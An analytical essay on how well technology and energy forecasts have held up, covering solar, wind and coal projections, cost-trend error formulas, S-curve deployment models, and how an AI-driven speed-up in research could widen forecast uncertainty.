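Luu's explanation of why the futurists failed is more useful than his percentages. He argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of a curve without looking at what produced it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year every year within a decade. The real gain was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. The people Luu found more accurate knew their subject in detail. For instance, Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, got about half of nine predictions about computing right. But most of those predictions covered only the next five to ten years, and Luu admits he may have biased the comparison by picking Yegge because he remembered him as accurate.

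*Futurism's Track Record*, a post by someone who had tracked down many old predictions, suggests that futurists judge what will be feasible much better than when it will happen or how it will change society, though this is an impression rather than a count of which predictions came true. If this is right, a physicist's opinion that fusion power stations are possible deserves more trust than any predicted date for the first one.

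### Energy agencies

Energy agencies publish forecasts with numbers and dates every year, so their record is much easier to check. *Nobody knows the future of energy* (Dessler, 2026) compares what happened to American electricity with the yearly projections made since 2008 by the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency.

In 2008 the agency projected that electricity generation from coal would keep rising. Coal generation began falling immediately, but the agency did not project a long-term decline until 2023. It also underestimated how much gas generation would grow. Drillers had learned to extract gas from shale by fracturing the rock, which made gas cheap, and gas plants replaced much of the coal generation. The projections are more accurate for coal and gas combined because the two errors partly cancel. Dessler called the agency's pre-2015 projections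 for solar and wind "really bad".

These comparisons are a little unfair to the agency. Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* points out that the agency's baseline projections assume existing policies stay in place, while governments increasingly promoted renewable energy. Dessler found that the 2026 projections differ greatly from those of 2023 and 2025, because the earlier ones assumed President Biden's clean-energy subsidies and the latest assume their reversal. Still, policy doesn't explain why the agency missed the effect of shale gas on coal.

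The International Energy Agency has a similar record for the world as a whole. According to pv magazine, researchers who checked all its World Energy Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate and its projections of solar power far too low. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the solar panels actually installed, but then projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level.

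The International Energy Agency's 2018 outlook had yearly solar installations falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. In 2025 the agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts to be installed that year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Commercial forecasters also forecast too little growth. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, but the industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, during the pandemic.

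The agency's 2025 outlook has solar additions averaging between 540 and 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Like its earlier forecasts, this one is flat, but it starts from a much higher level. Actual additions may not turn out several times higher again, because the trend in the agency's errors can stop like any other. The agency expects installations to slow between 2026 and 2028, partly because of China, and every growing market slows eventually.

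### Experts, trend lines and cost

Agencies projected too little solar power partly because they expected it to stay expensive. Large computer models of the economy and climate assumed on average that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, according to a summary of *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the assumed rate would have cut costs by 23%, while the actual rate cut them by about 80%.

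*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful comparison of methods. It compares forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with their actual costs that year. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers question specialists and record a range of possible costs with probabilities. The rest came from four simple statistical models that used only data from before the forecast date. Some of these models used Wright's law, and others used an exponential time trend, in which cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.

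The models forecast costs better than the experts did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an Italian climate research centre's account of the study, explains that each forecast range ran from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so the true cost should have fallen inside it nine times in ten. It fell inside the models' ranges much more often than inside the experts'. The models' middle estimates were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies.

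The models and the experts both tended to be too pessimistic, and in five of the six cases their middle estimates were higher than the real cost. The researchers warn against concluding that models always beat experts. Six technologies is a small sample, and the costs of energy technologies tend to move together, so the sample provides fewer than six independent tests. The longest horizon was ten years, which is barely long-range. A technology that nobody has built, such as a fusion power station, has no past costs to put into a model, so expert opinion may be the only basis for a forecast.

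Expert forecasts of wind power costs changed substantially in five years. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports surveys from 2015 and 2020. Costs fell much faster between the two surveys than the first group of experts had expected. In 2020, experts predicted that costs would fall a further 37 to 49% by 2050, to half of what the first group had predicted.

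Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that this kind of overconfidence is common. Reviews of past expert forecasts often find that the true value falls outside the expert's range too frequently. Meng and colleagues also found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030 costs, which is worrying given how the experts and models had performed for 2019.

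Experts may do better if asked about a technology's design rather than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues tested in 2024. They asked experts how complex each part of a technology is and how much engineers must customise it for each site. They then used the answers and the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast cost would fall with each doubling of production. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. The method looks promising for fusion because engineers can judge how complicated a reactor is long before anyone knows its price.

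Forecasters have become less pessimistic, but apparently not by enough. In *Are we too pessimistic?* (2025), Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues collected more than 150 scenarios from 40 studies published since 2020. Most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to what buyers were already paying. For large solar plants in the United States, projected investment costs in 2050 were 30% higher than current ones. The team put the world average for such plants at about $500 per kilowatt at the end of 2023, while average projections for 2050 ran from $160 to $630. The team attributes the spread to outdated data, different assumptions about how fast costs fall as production grows, and regional differences in non-equipment costs.

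Most of these 2050 forecasts could still prove right only if costs stopped falling almost immediately. Battery costs have also fallen faster than predicted. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Plummeting prices for solar power and storage make global climate transition cheaper* puts them under $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage, well below what a paper published two years earlier had predicted for 2030.

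Forecasters can overcorrect for past underestimates. Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026) constructed a scenario in which the cost declines of the past 15 years continue until 2050, to show owners of older power plants the risk they face. If solar prices kept falling at the recent rate it reports, 14% a year, solar would cost about 2% of today's price by 2050, even though labour, land and grid connections might not get cheaper. Forecasters were too optimistic about nuclear power for decades, for example when they predicted breeder reactors and fusion-powered factories in the 1960s.

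### Forecasting a change of pace

Extending a trend requires assuming a shape for it, and that assumption can matter more than the data. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the 1900s that coal output kept doubling and took this as a sign of a general law of acceleration. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output grew roughly tenfold between 1900 and 2025, whereas doubling every ten years would have increased it almost 6,000-fold.

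Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, prefers the S-curve, in which growth is fast at first and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people online to settle at around 72%, though he warned that this estimate was only notional. In the United States the share has since reached about 92% and is still rising. Fisher and Severini say that an S-curve is as much an assumption as an exponential, and that people who argue about the future of AI are often arguing about which curve history follows.

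They think that people who expect AI to transform society carry the heavier burden of proof, because they must assume that progress will continue exponentially. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, whose predictions of accelerating progress mostly came true late or not at all. It is less fair to people who expect acceleration because AI systems will do the research, since they are reasoning from a cause rather than extrapolating a trend. A forecast that research will continue at today's pace also needs to be justified.

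Nearly all the forecasts in these studies were for years when the pace of research depended on humans, so no forecast made before a tenfold speed-up has been checked after one. The studies include smaller changes of pace, which forecasters predicted poorly. Human engineers cut the cost of solar power several times faster than assumed in the large models, and drillers changed the American electricity supply within a few years. Forecasters who missed these changes would probably also miss the effect of AI.

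Even the International Energy Agency's success in forecasting total energy demand may not carry over to a period of AI acceleration. Demand depends largely on population and economic growth, which usually change slowly worldwide. If AI made economies grow ten times faster, demand could become as hard to predict as solar power has been. Experts' ranges were too narrow even without AI acceleration, so forecasters who take that possibility seriously should use wider ones. Past errors give only a minimum for how much to widen them.

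## How forecast errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a technology's own price record to calculate how wide a cost forecast's range should be, then tested the method on dozens of other technologies. Models of this general kind did better than the experts in the comparison by Meng and colleagues.

### A random walk with a trend

The method starts from an exponential trend, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Taking the natural logarithm of cost simplifies this to a constant yearly subtraction. A yearly fall of 0.10 in log cost is a fall of about 10% in cost.

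Real costs don't fall smoothly. A forecaster could draw the best straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extend it, but this treats every departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the log cost in year *t*, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and *n*ₜ is a random shock. Each year's cost builds on the previous year's, so shocks accumulate. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 20% too.

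To make a forecast, one takes the latest cost and applies the average yearly change once for each year ahead. The expected squared error in log cost is then

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of the yearly noise, *τ* is the horizon in years, and *m* is the number of years of data.

The *τ* inside the brackets accounts for future shocks. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the squared error from shocks grows in proportion to the horizon, and the error itself grows only with the horizon's square root. The *τ*²/*m* accounts for not knowing the drift exactly. If the estimated rate of decline is wrong by one percentage point, the forecast is off by about 10% after ten years and 20% after twenty, so this error grows in proportion to the horizon. A longer record reduces it. The two contributions are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that, uncertainty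 about the drift contributes more than future shocks.

Suppose the yearly noise is 0.15, which is about right for solar panels, and a forecaster uses 20 years of data to predict cost 20 years ahead. The squared error is 0.15² × (20 + 20) = 0.9, which gives a standard deviation of 0.95 in log cost. Since *e* to the power 0.95 is about 2.6, the true cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of landing within a factor of 2.6 of the forecast. If cost has been falling by 0.10 a year in log terms, the central forecast is 14% of today's cost and the range runs from 5% to 35%. A planner could still use this wide range, because even its top is far below today's cost.

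### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly chemicals but also energy, computer hardware, household goods and food, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each of the other 53, they started from every possible past year, estimated the drift and the noise from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. They divided each error by the technology's own noise so that they could pool errors across technologies.

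The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implied, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that come in runs, so a year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for this correlation, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all of the twenty horizons. But they chose that value to match the errors. When they estimated it directly from the price records, the average was only about 0.25. The parameter may be making up for other faults in the model, though it is still impressive that a single value fits so many horizons.

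The correction matters at long range. The table shows its effect in the same example, with noise of 0.15 and 20 years of data. The last row uses the horizon of DNV's forecast for 2060.

| Horizon | Contribution of future shocks (*τ*) | Contribution of the uncertain trend (*τ*²/*m*) | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 1.25 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.6 |
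| 10 years | 10 | 5 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.2 |
| 20 years | 20 | 20 | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |
| 34 years | 34 | 57.8 | factor of 4.2 | factor of 7 |

The bottom row goes well beyond the evidence. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough to test a 20-year forecast, and only three (milk, magnesium and aluminium) are long enough to test a 34-year one. There are also signs that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

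The choice of technologies also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which nobody could have done at the time. Nuclear power was among the 13 technologies they dropped. A forecaster in 1970 might well have included it, expected its cost to fall, and been badly wrong. The hindcasts therefore measure how well one can forecast the cost of a technology that keeps improving, but a forecaster also has to allow for the chance that it won't.

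### Rates of progress differ, but they last

The costs of solar power, coal and nuclear power have changed in very different ways. Solar modules (the finished panels) cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. From 1980 the average decline was about 10% a year. The price of coal, after inflation, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of electricity from American nuclear plants roughly doubled or tripled in the decades after the first ones opened.

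These figures show how far apart the trends can be, though they aren't directly comparable, because a module is only one part of a solar plant and the nuclear figure covers a whole power station. In the full set of records, the cost of sequencing DNA fell by more than half each year, the cost of transistors by about 40%, and the cost of wind turbines in Denmark by about 4%.

Farmer and Lafond used another hindcast to test whether technologies tend to keep their past rates of progress, or whether coal could just as easily start getting cheaper now while solar gets dearer. Forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record behind each forecast from four yearly changes to 16, by about as much as one would expect if each technology had a fixed rate. If rates kept changing, older data would have been misleading, and forecasts based on only the last few years would have done best. Some trends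 did break, and the hindcast errors include those cases, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless.

There is also reason to expect the trend for coal to last. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and a typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Even doubling that efficiency would, all else equal, cut the cost of the electricity by only about 20%, whereas solar modules have been halving in price about every seven years.

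Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of solar module prices that readers can now check. It starts from $0.82 a watt in 2013 and uses 33 yearly price changes. In 2013 dollars, the central forecast is about $0.30 for 2023 and $0.15 for 2030. The 95% range for 2030 runs from about $0.02 to a little over $1, and they gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

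Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues put the average cost of a large solar plant at about $500 per kilowatt at the end of 2023, and DNV says that panels make up 18% of such a plant's cost. Together these figures imply a panel price of about $0.09 a watt, less than a third of the central forecast for 2023 and already below the one for 2030. After adjusting for inflation, the price is around the bottom edge of the 95% range for 2023. One such result doesn't prove that the range was too narrow, because about one result in forty should fall below it. The trend was more accurate than the energy models that projected solar costs falling by 2.6% a year, but its central forecast was still too high.

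### Counting production instead of years

An exponential time trend treats progress as if it came with the calendar. Wright's law instead ties it to cumulative production, the total that factories have ever made. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, built a version with the same kind of accumulating noise:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *ω*(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁) + *n*ₜ

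Here *x* is the logarithm of cumulative production, and *ω* measures how strongly cost responds to it. For solar modules, they estimated *ω* at −0.38. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies cost by 2 to the power −0.38, or 0.77, a fall of 23%.

The expected squared error is similar to the earlier one. Future shocks again contribute *τ*. The uncertain trend now contributes the square of the total growth in log production over the forecast period, divided by the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth. If production grows at a steady rate *r*, this is (*τr*)²/(*mr*²), which simplifies to *τ*²/*m*, the same as before.

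The central forecasts also match when production grows steadily. Cumulative production of solar modules grew by about 0.318 a year in log terms, doubling every 2.2 years. Multiplying 0.318 by 0.38 gives a decline in log cost of 0.121 a year. When Lafond and colleagues ignored production and measured the yearly decline directly, they also got 0.121.

They then ran hindcasts on 51 products, nearly all from the earlier set. They gave Wright's law the true future production, a large advantage because no real forecaster would know it. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, and when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

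This happens because a running total is much smoother than the yearly figures. The log growth of magnesium production, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with only 0.21 for cumulative production. Cumulative production grew at a nearly steady rate for most of the products, so it is hard to tell from the data whether costs depend on cumulative production or on time. A forecaster can ignore the question while growth stays steady, but not if it speeds up.

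If production causes costs to fall, governments can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, so they need to know whether it does even if the pace of research doesn't change. Lafond and colleagues point out that nobody has established the cause. Falling costs could be raising production, because cheaper products sell better. Firms may also spend more on research when they expect to produce more, in which case the research would be causing much of the fall in costs.

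In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) used Wright's law to forecast the whole energy system. They forecast that if solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and electrolysers (machines that split water to make hydrogen) all keep growing at recent rates for about another decade, their costs should fall so far that a fast move away from fossil fuels would probably save the world trillions of dollars. This result depends heavily on the assumption that production causes costs to fall. If costs fall mainly with time, a country that builds early pays more for its panels and gets less in return.

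### From cost to deployment

DNV's 46% is a forecast of how much solar power people will use, and past trends are a poorer guide to use than to cost. Farmer and Lafond warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. They included one deployment forecast, as an illustration. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for 30 years, and if that continued, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar will not reach that share by then. It supplied about 10% of the world's electricity in 2025, by DNV's count, and electricity accounts for only about 40% of energy use, so its share of all energy is about 4%. The International Energy Agency scenario they compared their forecast with, in which solar supplied 16% of electricity in 2050, now looks far too low.

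A technology's growth can't stay exponential forever, because it can't take more than the whole market. Most forecasters therefore use an S-curve, in which growth stops at a ceiling, but early data contain very little information about how high that ceiling is. Two research groups published ways around this problem in 2026 and reached very different answers.

*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of individual countries. Growth is erratic until a technology takes off, and then it accelerates. Solar typically takes off when it supplies about 1% of a country's electricity. In many countries, growth has then settled into a fairly steady yearly increase, with occasional spurts when policy changes, rather than slowing soon after its peak as in the usual S-curve. By 2023, solar had taken off in 90 countries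 and onshore wind in 63.

Their model, PROLONG, uses the countries that started early to estimate what will happen in the rest. The team simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, with different take-off dates and growth curves. A machine-learning program then learned how the early national records in each world related to that world's eventual total, and the team applied the program to the real national records. As a test, they used only data up to 2015 to forecast shares of the world's electricity in 2023.

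| | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| PROLONG's central forecast | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Exponential growth | 13% | 12% |
| Ordinary S-curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| What happened | 7% | 5.3% |

PROLONG was clearly the most accurate, and it also did better than the alternatives on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. But the forecasts in this test covered only eight years, and for each technology the team picked the version of the model that did best in hindcasts, which makes the results look somewhat better than a real forecast would have been.

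In PROLONG's central forecast, solar supplies about 21% of the world's electricity in 2050 and onshore wind about 26%. The 90% range for solar runs from 10% to 47%. Jakhmola and colleagues say that the model can't capture sudden breaks with the past, such as those caused by geopolitical upheavals.

The solar forecast may already be too low. Its central estimate is that solar will supply 12.3% of the world's electricity in 2030, with a 95% chance that the share stays below about 18%. The International Energy Agency expects the world to add at least 540 gigawatts of solar a year. At the 16% capacity factor in DNV's forecast, each year's new panels would generate about 760 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.4% of the electricity the world generated in 2024. Starting from DNV's figure of 10% in 2025, five years of these additions would bring solar's share to about 18% in 2030, even if demand grew by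 a fifth. The agency could be wrong, but nearly all its past solar forecasts were too low.

### 120 histories of growth

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that Farmer and Lafond helped to supervise, looked at other technologies instead of other countries. Wagenvoort and his co-authors found 1,362 records of growth and narrowed them to 120 technologies that had nearly finished spreading, from canals to mobile phones. After they rescaled each record for its speed, timing and final size, the curves looked remarkably alike, and one formula explained 93% of the variation:

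growth rate = *k*(1 − (*Y*/*L*)^(2/3))

*Y* is the amount in use, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate at the start. When *Y* is tiny, growth is nearly exponential at the rate *k*. As *Y* approaches *L*, growth falls to zero.

Explaining a finished curve is much easier than predicting an unfinished one, so hindcasts were run as well. When a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the central forecast of its later size was typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. The forecast ranges were somewhat too narrow, so they were widened to fit the record.

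They applied the method to solar and wind power. The central forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours (80,000 terawatt-hours) a year, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. In 2024, the world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity, including 1.9 from solar.

Nearly all of that range comes from the unknown ceiling. Solar is still growing almost exponentially, so the data fit a slowdown starting tomorrow or decades from now. Wagenvoort estimates that solar has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling, with a central estimate of 2.2%. Dividing 1.9 petawatt-hours by these percentages gives ceilings of about 630, 14 and 86 petawatt-hours, which are not far from the top, bottom and middle of the forecast for 2050. More years of data will hardly narrow the range until growth begins to slow.

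The typical error of a factor of two applies to technologies that have reached at least 5% of their ceiling. Solar probably hasn't, so the figure is no guide to solar. The 120 technologies had also all succeeded, and the formula leaves out cost, competition and demand. The central forecast of 80 petawatt-hours is roughly all the useful energy the world now consumes, and 470 petawatt-hours, about six times as much, would be produced only if there were demand for it.

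### Why the two forecasts differ

PROLONG forecasts solar's share of electricity, so comparing it with the thesis requires a forecast of total demand. Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) puts demand at 56 petawatt-hours in 2050. At that level, PROLONG's central forecast for solar is about 12 petawatt-hours, with a 90% range of 5 to 26. The central forecast in the thesis is almost seven times higher, and the two ranges overlap only between 13 and 26 petawatt-hours.

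Part of the gap comes from the units, because a share can't exceed 100% and the thesis puts no such limit on energy. Its central forecast for solar is larger than Rystad Energy's figure for the whole electricity system. That forecast makes sense only if cheap solar power also replaces fuel in heating, transport and industry, or if people find large new uses for electricity.

The rest of the difference between the forecasts comes mainly from how each group interprets a slowdown. For wind, the thesis gives a central forecast of 5 petawatt-hours in 2050, with a 90% range from 4 to 17, while PROLONG's central share for onshore wind alone would come to about 14. Wind power's growth rate has begun to fall worldwide. In the thesis, a falling growth rate is a sign that the ceiling is getting close, and wind is probably already 43% of the way there. Jakhmola and colleagues saw national growth slow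 and then pick up again after a change of policy, so they allow for further spurts.

The positions are reversed for solar. The thesis finds no slowdown in global solar growth, so it allows exponential growth to continue for some time. PROLONG relies on evidence from the countries that adopted solar first. Many of them have already moved from accelerating growth to steady yearly additions as grids filled up and local opposition grew, and PROLONG expects the other countries to do the same.

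Costs may support the thesis on solar. Wagenvoort cites a forecast, based on past cost trends, that solar power will have a levelised cost of $0.008 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, against $0.035 for wind. DNV's 2023 edition put solar at $0.021. If solar power cost less than a cent per kilowatt-hour, people might well pay for the storage and power lines it now lacks, but cheaper panels would not speed up planning disputes.

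DNV's forecast for 2060 falls between those of PROLONG and the thesis. Its 46% is about equal to the top of PROLONG's 90% range for 2050. That corresponds to 38.6 petawatt-hours, about half the thesis's central forecast for 2050. DNV's forecast is therefore optimistic if the rest of the world follows the early adopters of solar power, and cautious if solar grows as canals and mobile phones did.

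## What acceleration does to a trend

PROLONG, the S-curve thesis and the formulas for errors in cost forecasts all assume that people will keep developing and adopting technology at roughly the historical pace. The error formulas can also be used to work out what happens to a forecast if AI changes that pace. The speed-ups, cost floors and yearly probabilities in the calculations below are illustrations, not estimates of what AI will do.

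### A slope stretched beyond its data

Suppose a young technology's log cumulative production has grown by 0.10 a year for 20 years while its log cost has fallen by 0.05 a year, so its experience curve has a slope of −0.5. Then AI-run factories triple the growth of log cumulative production to 0.30 a year, and a forecaster wants to know the cost 20 years from now.

Lafond and colleagues derived the expected squared error for a case like this, in which production grows at a different rate from before:

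*K*²[*τ* + (*τ*²/*m*) × *g*²/(*r*² + *σ*²)]

As before, *K* is the yearly noise, *τ* the horizon and *m* the length of the record. The new symbols are *g*, the average future growth of log cumulative production, *r*, its average past growth, and *σ*, how much past growth varied from year to year. If past growth was perfectly steady, *σ* is zero and the fraction is the square of *g*/*r*, which is 9 here.

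The square appears because the forecaster multiplies an uncertain slope by total future growth. Over the past 20 years, log cumulative production grew by 2. If it grows by another 2, an error of 0.1 in the slope makes the forecast of log cost wrong by 0.2. If it grows by 6, the same slope error makes the forecast wrong by 0.6, and the squared forecast error is nine times as large.

The table uses yearly noise of 0.15, a 20-year record and a 20-year horizon.

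| Future growth as a multiple of past growth | Contribution of future shocks | Contribution of the uncertain slope | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | factor of 2.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | factor of 2.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | factor of 4.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 180 | factor of 8.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,000 | factor of about 850 |

If growth is ten times the old rate, the forecast is worthless. At three times, it is poor but still useful for some purposes, because the central forecast falls as the range widens. Without the speed-up, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost, with a one-standard-deviation range of 14% to 95%. With growth at three times the old rate, the central forecast is 5%, with a range of 0.6% to 42%. The actual cost is then harder to predict, but we can be more confident that it will at least halve, since the chance of that rises from 63% to 86%.

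The factor of 8.3 depends on several assumptions. A 40-year record would reduce it to 4.8. More uneven growth in the past would also reduce it, by making it easier to see how cost responds to production. If growth had been as uneven as that of solar panels, the factor would be about 7. The formula also assumes that shocks keep arriving at the old yearly rate. If three years' worth arrived every year, the factor would rise to about 10.

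The formula also assumes that the true slope stays the same and that the forecaster has merely measured it inaccurately. AI might change the slope, for instance by learning more from each unit that a factory makes. Forecasters could not predict such a change from past data, so it seems safer to treat 8.3 as a minimum.

### Research-years and calendar years

The exponential time trend has a different weakness. It counts calendar years, which works if each year contains about as much research as the one before. Suppose instead that progress depends on research rather than time, and call the progress made in an ordinary year a research-year. If AI makes research ten times faster, the next 20 calendar years contain 200 research-years.

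A cost that falls by 10% a year drops to 12% of its starting level after 20 years. After 200 research-years at that rate, it would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 0.7 billionths, of its starting level. If solar panels fell that far from their 2023 price of roughly $0.09 a watt, the panels for all 28.1 terawatts in DNV's forecast for 2060 would cost about $1,800, less than the glass for one small solar farm costs.

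Ten times as much research might not bring ten times the progress, since researchers could duplicate one another's work or run out of easy improvements. But even a threefold speed-up would give 60 research-years and reduce the cost to 0.2% of today's. The trend must eventually end, because materials and ultimately physics set a minimum cost.

A simple way to include a floor is to let only the part of the cost above it shrink:

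cost = floor + (today's cost − floor) × 0.9ⁿ

where *n* is the number of research-years. Suppose the floor is 20% of today's cost. After 20 research-years the cost is 30% of today's. If the forecaster has the rate wrong, and the part above the floor really shrinks by 5% a year, the cost is 49%. After 200 research-years it is 20% at either rate.

If faster research brings a technology's cost down to its floor before the forecast date, the forecaster needs to know the floor but no longer needs to know the rate of decline, which was the hard part of an ordinary trend forecast. A forecast that assumes a floor of 20% of today's cost will be four times too high if the floor is actually 5%. An engineer who knows how much glass, silicon and metal a solar panel needs may be a better guide than a statistician with 40 years of prices, though AI could also find ways to use less of each material.

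Technologies have changed pace before. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Even without AI, a forecaster should therefore hesitate to extend a constant yearly rate of improvement to 2100.

### What makes costs fall

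Whether AI speeds up a particular trend depends on what was causing it, which is hard to identify because time, research and production have usually risen together. Even where costs seem to fall simply with time, the actual cause is something that advances fairly steadily each year, such as general scientific knowledge, and AI might speed that up too.

The table applies three explanations to the young technology in the first example, whose log cost has fallen by 0.05 a year. It gives the central forecast for 20 years ahead as a percentage of today's cost.

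| Next 20 years | Cost follows time | Cost follows production | Cost follows research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything continues as before | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Research triples, production grows as before | 37% | 37% | 5% |
| Research triples, production grows half as fast | 37% | 61% | 5% |
| Research continues as before, production grows three times as fast | 37% | 5% | 37% |

AI could easily speed up research without speeding up production. AI systems have screened about 32 million candidate battery materials, while experiments and conventional simulations have covered about 200,000, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025). Screening does not add to cumulative battery production. Someone still has to test the promising materials and build factories to make them, which may take years.

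Even without AI, the explanations predict very different prices for solar panels. At DNV's capacity factor, solar's 10% share of electricity in 2025 implies about 2.2 terawatts of panels. Growth to 28.1 terawatts by 2060 would be about 0.07 a year in log terms, compared with 0.318 in the record that Lafond and colleagues used. At that slower rate, their experience curve would put the price of panels in 2060 at about 38% of today's, and their time trend would put it at 1.4%. Counting replacements for worn-out panels would slightly lower the experience curve's figure.

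The evidence about what causes costs to fall is mixed. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study that found the experience curve vastly better than a time trend at forecasting costs, but their own hindcasts found little difference between the two. They also cite Funk and Magee, who found that some technologies improved a good deal before much had been produced. Magee and others later measured experience by yearly patents instead of production, and found that costs fell exponentially even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. This is some evidence against the experience curve, and perhaps also against the idea that costs simply follow research, though patents are a crude measure of research.

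AI acceleration would test whether research or production better explains falling costs. If research tripled while production grew as before, log cost would fall by 0.15 a year under the research explanation and 0.05 under the production explanation. The gap between the two forecasts would widen by 0.10 a year and, with yearly noise of 0.15, would take about nine years to reach twice the accumulated noise. If research became ten times faster, the gap would be that large within the first year. Forecasters could therefore miss the effect of a moderate speed-up on one technology's price for most of a decade, though they might notice it earlier by looking at many technologies together.

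### When acceleration might start

So far we have assumed that the speed-up begins immediately, but a forecaster doesn't know when it will begin, or whether it will. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that it starts, given that it hasn't already. The chance that the old pace lasts for *n* years is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.36 for 20 years, 0.17 for the 34 years to 2060 and 0.08 for 50 years. A forecast for 2076 that extends the old trend therefore relies on a pace that has only an 8% chance of lasting that long, however well the trend did in hindcasts.

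The remedy is to make a forecast for each case, multiply it by that case's probability and add up the results. The table does this for the chance that the young technology's cost falls below a tenth of today's within 20 years. Acceleration again means that cumulative production grows three times as fast. For simplicity, the calculation treats any acceleration that starts in the first ten years as starting after five, and any that starts later as starting after fifteen.

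| Case | Probability of the case | Chance that cost falls below a tenth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration within 20 years | 0.36 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Acceleration starts in the second ten years | 0.24 | 25% | 0.06 |
| Acceleration starts in the first ten years | 0.40 | 54% | 0.22 |
| All cases | 1.00 | | 0.31 |

A forecaster who ignored acceleration would say 8%, and one who allowed for it would say 31%. The 31% depends on the 5% yearly chance, which comes from judgement and not from the price record. A yearly chance of 1% would give 14%, and one of 10% would give 42%. People who disagree strongly about AI would therefore give quite different answers, but all of them would consider such a large fall possible but less likely than not. They could publish the probabilities they used so that readers could substitute their own.

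Past breaks in trend did not ruin the hindcasts by Farmer and Lafond, which is the best reason to think this worry is overdone. A threefold speed-up would turn a yearly price fall of 10% into one of 27%. That might not look unusual in their records, where several technologies fell in price even faster for decades.

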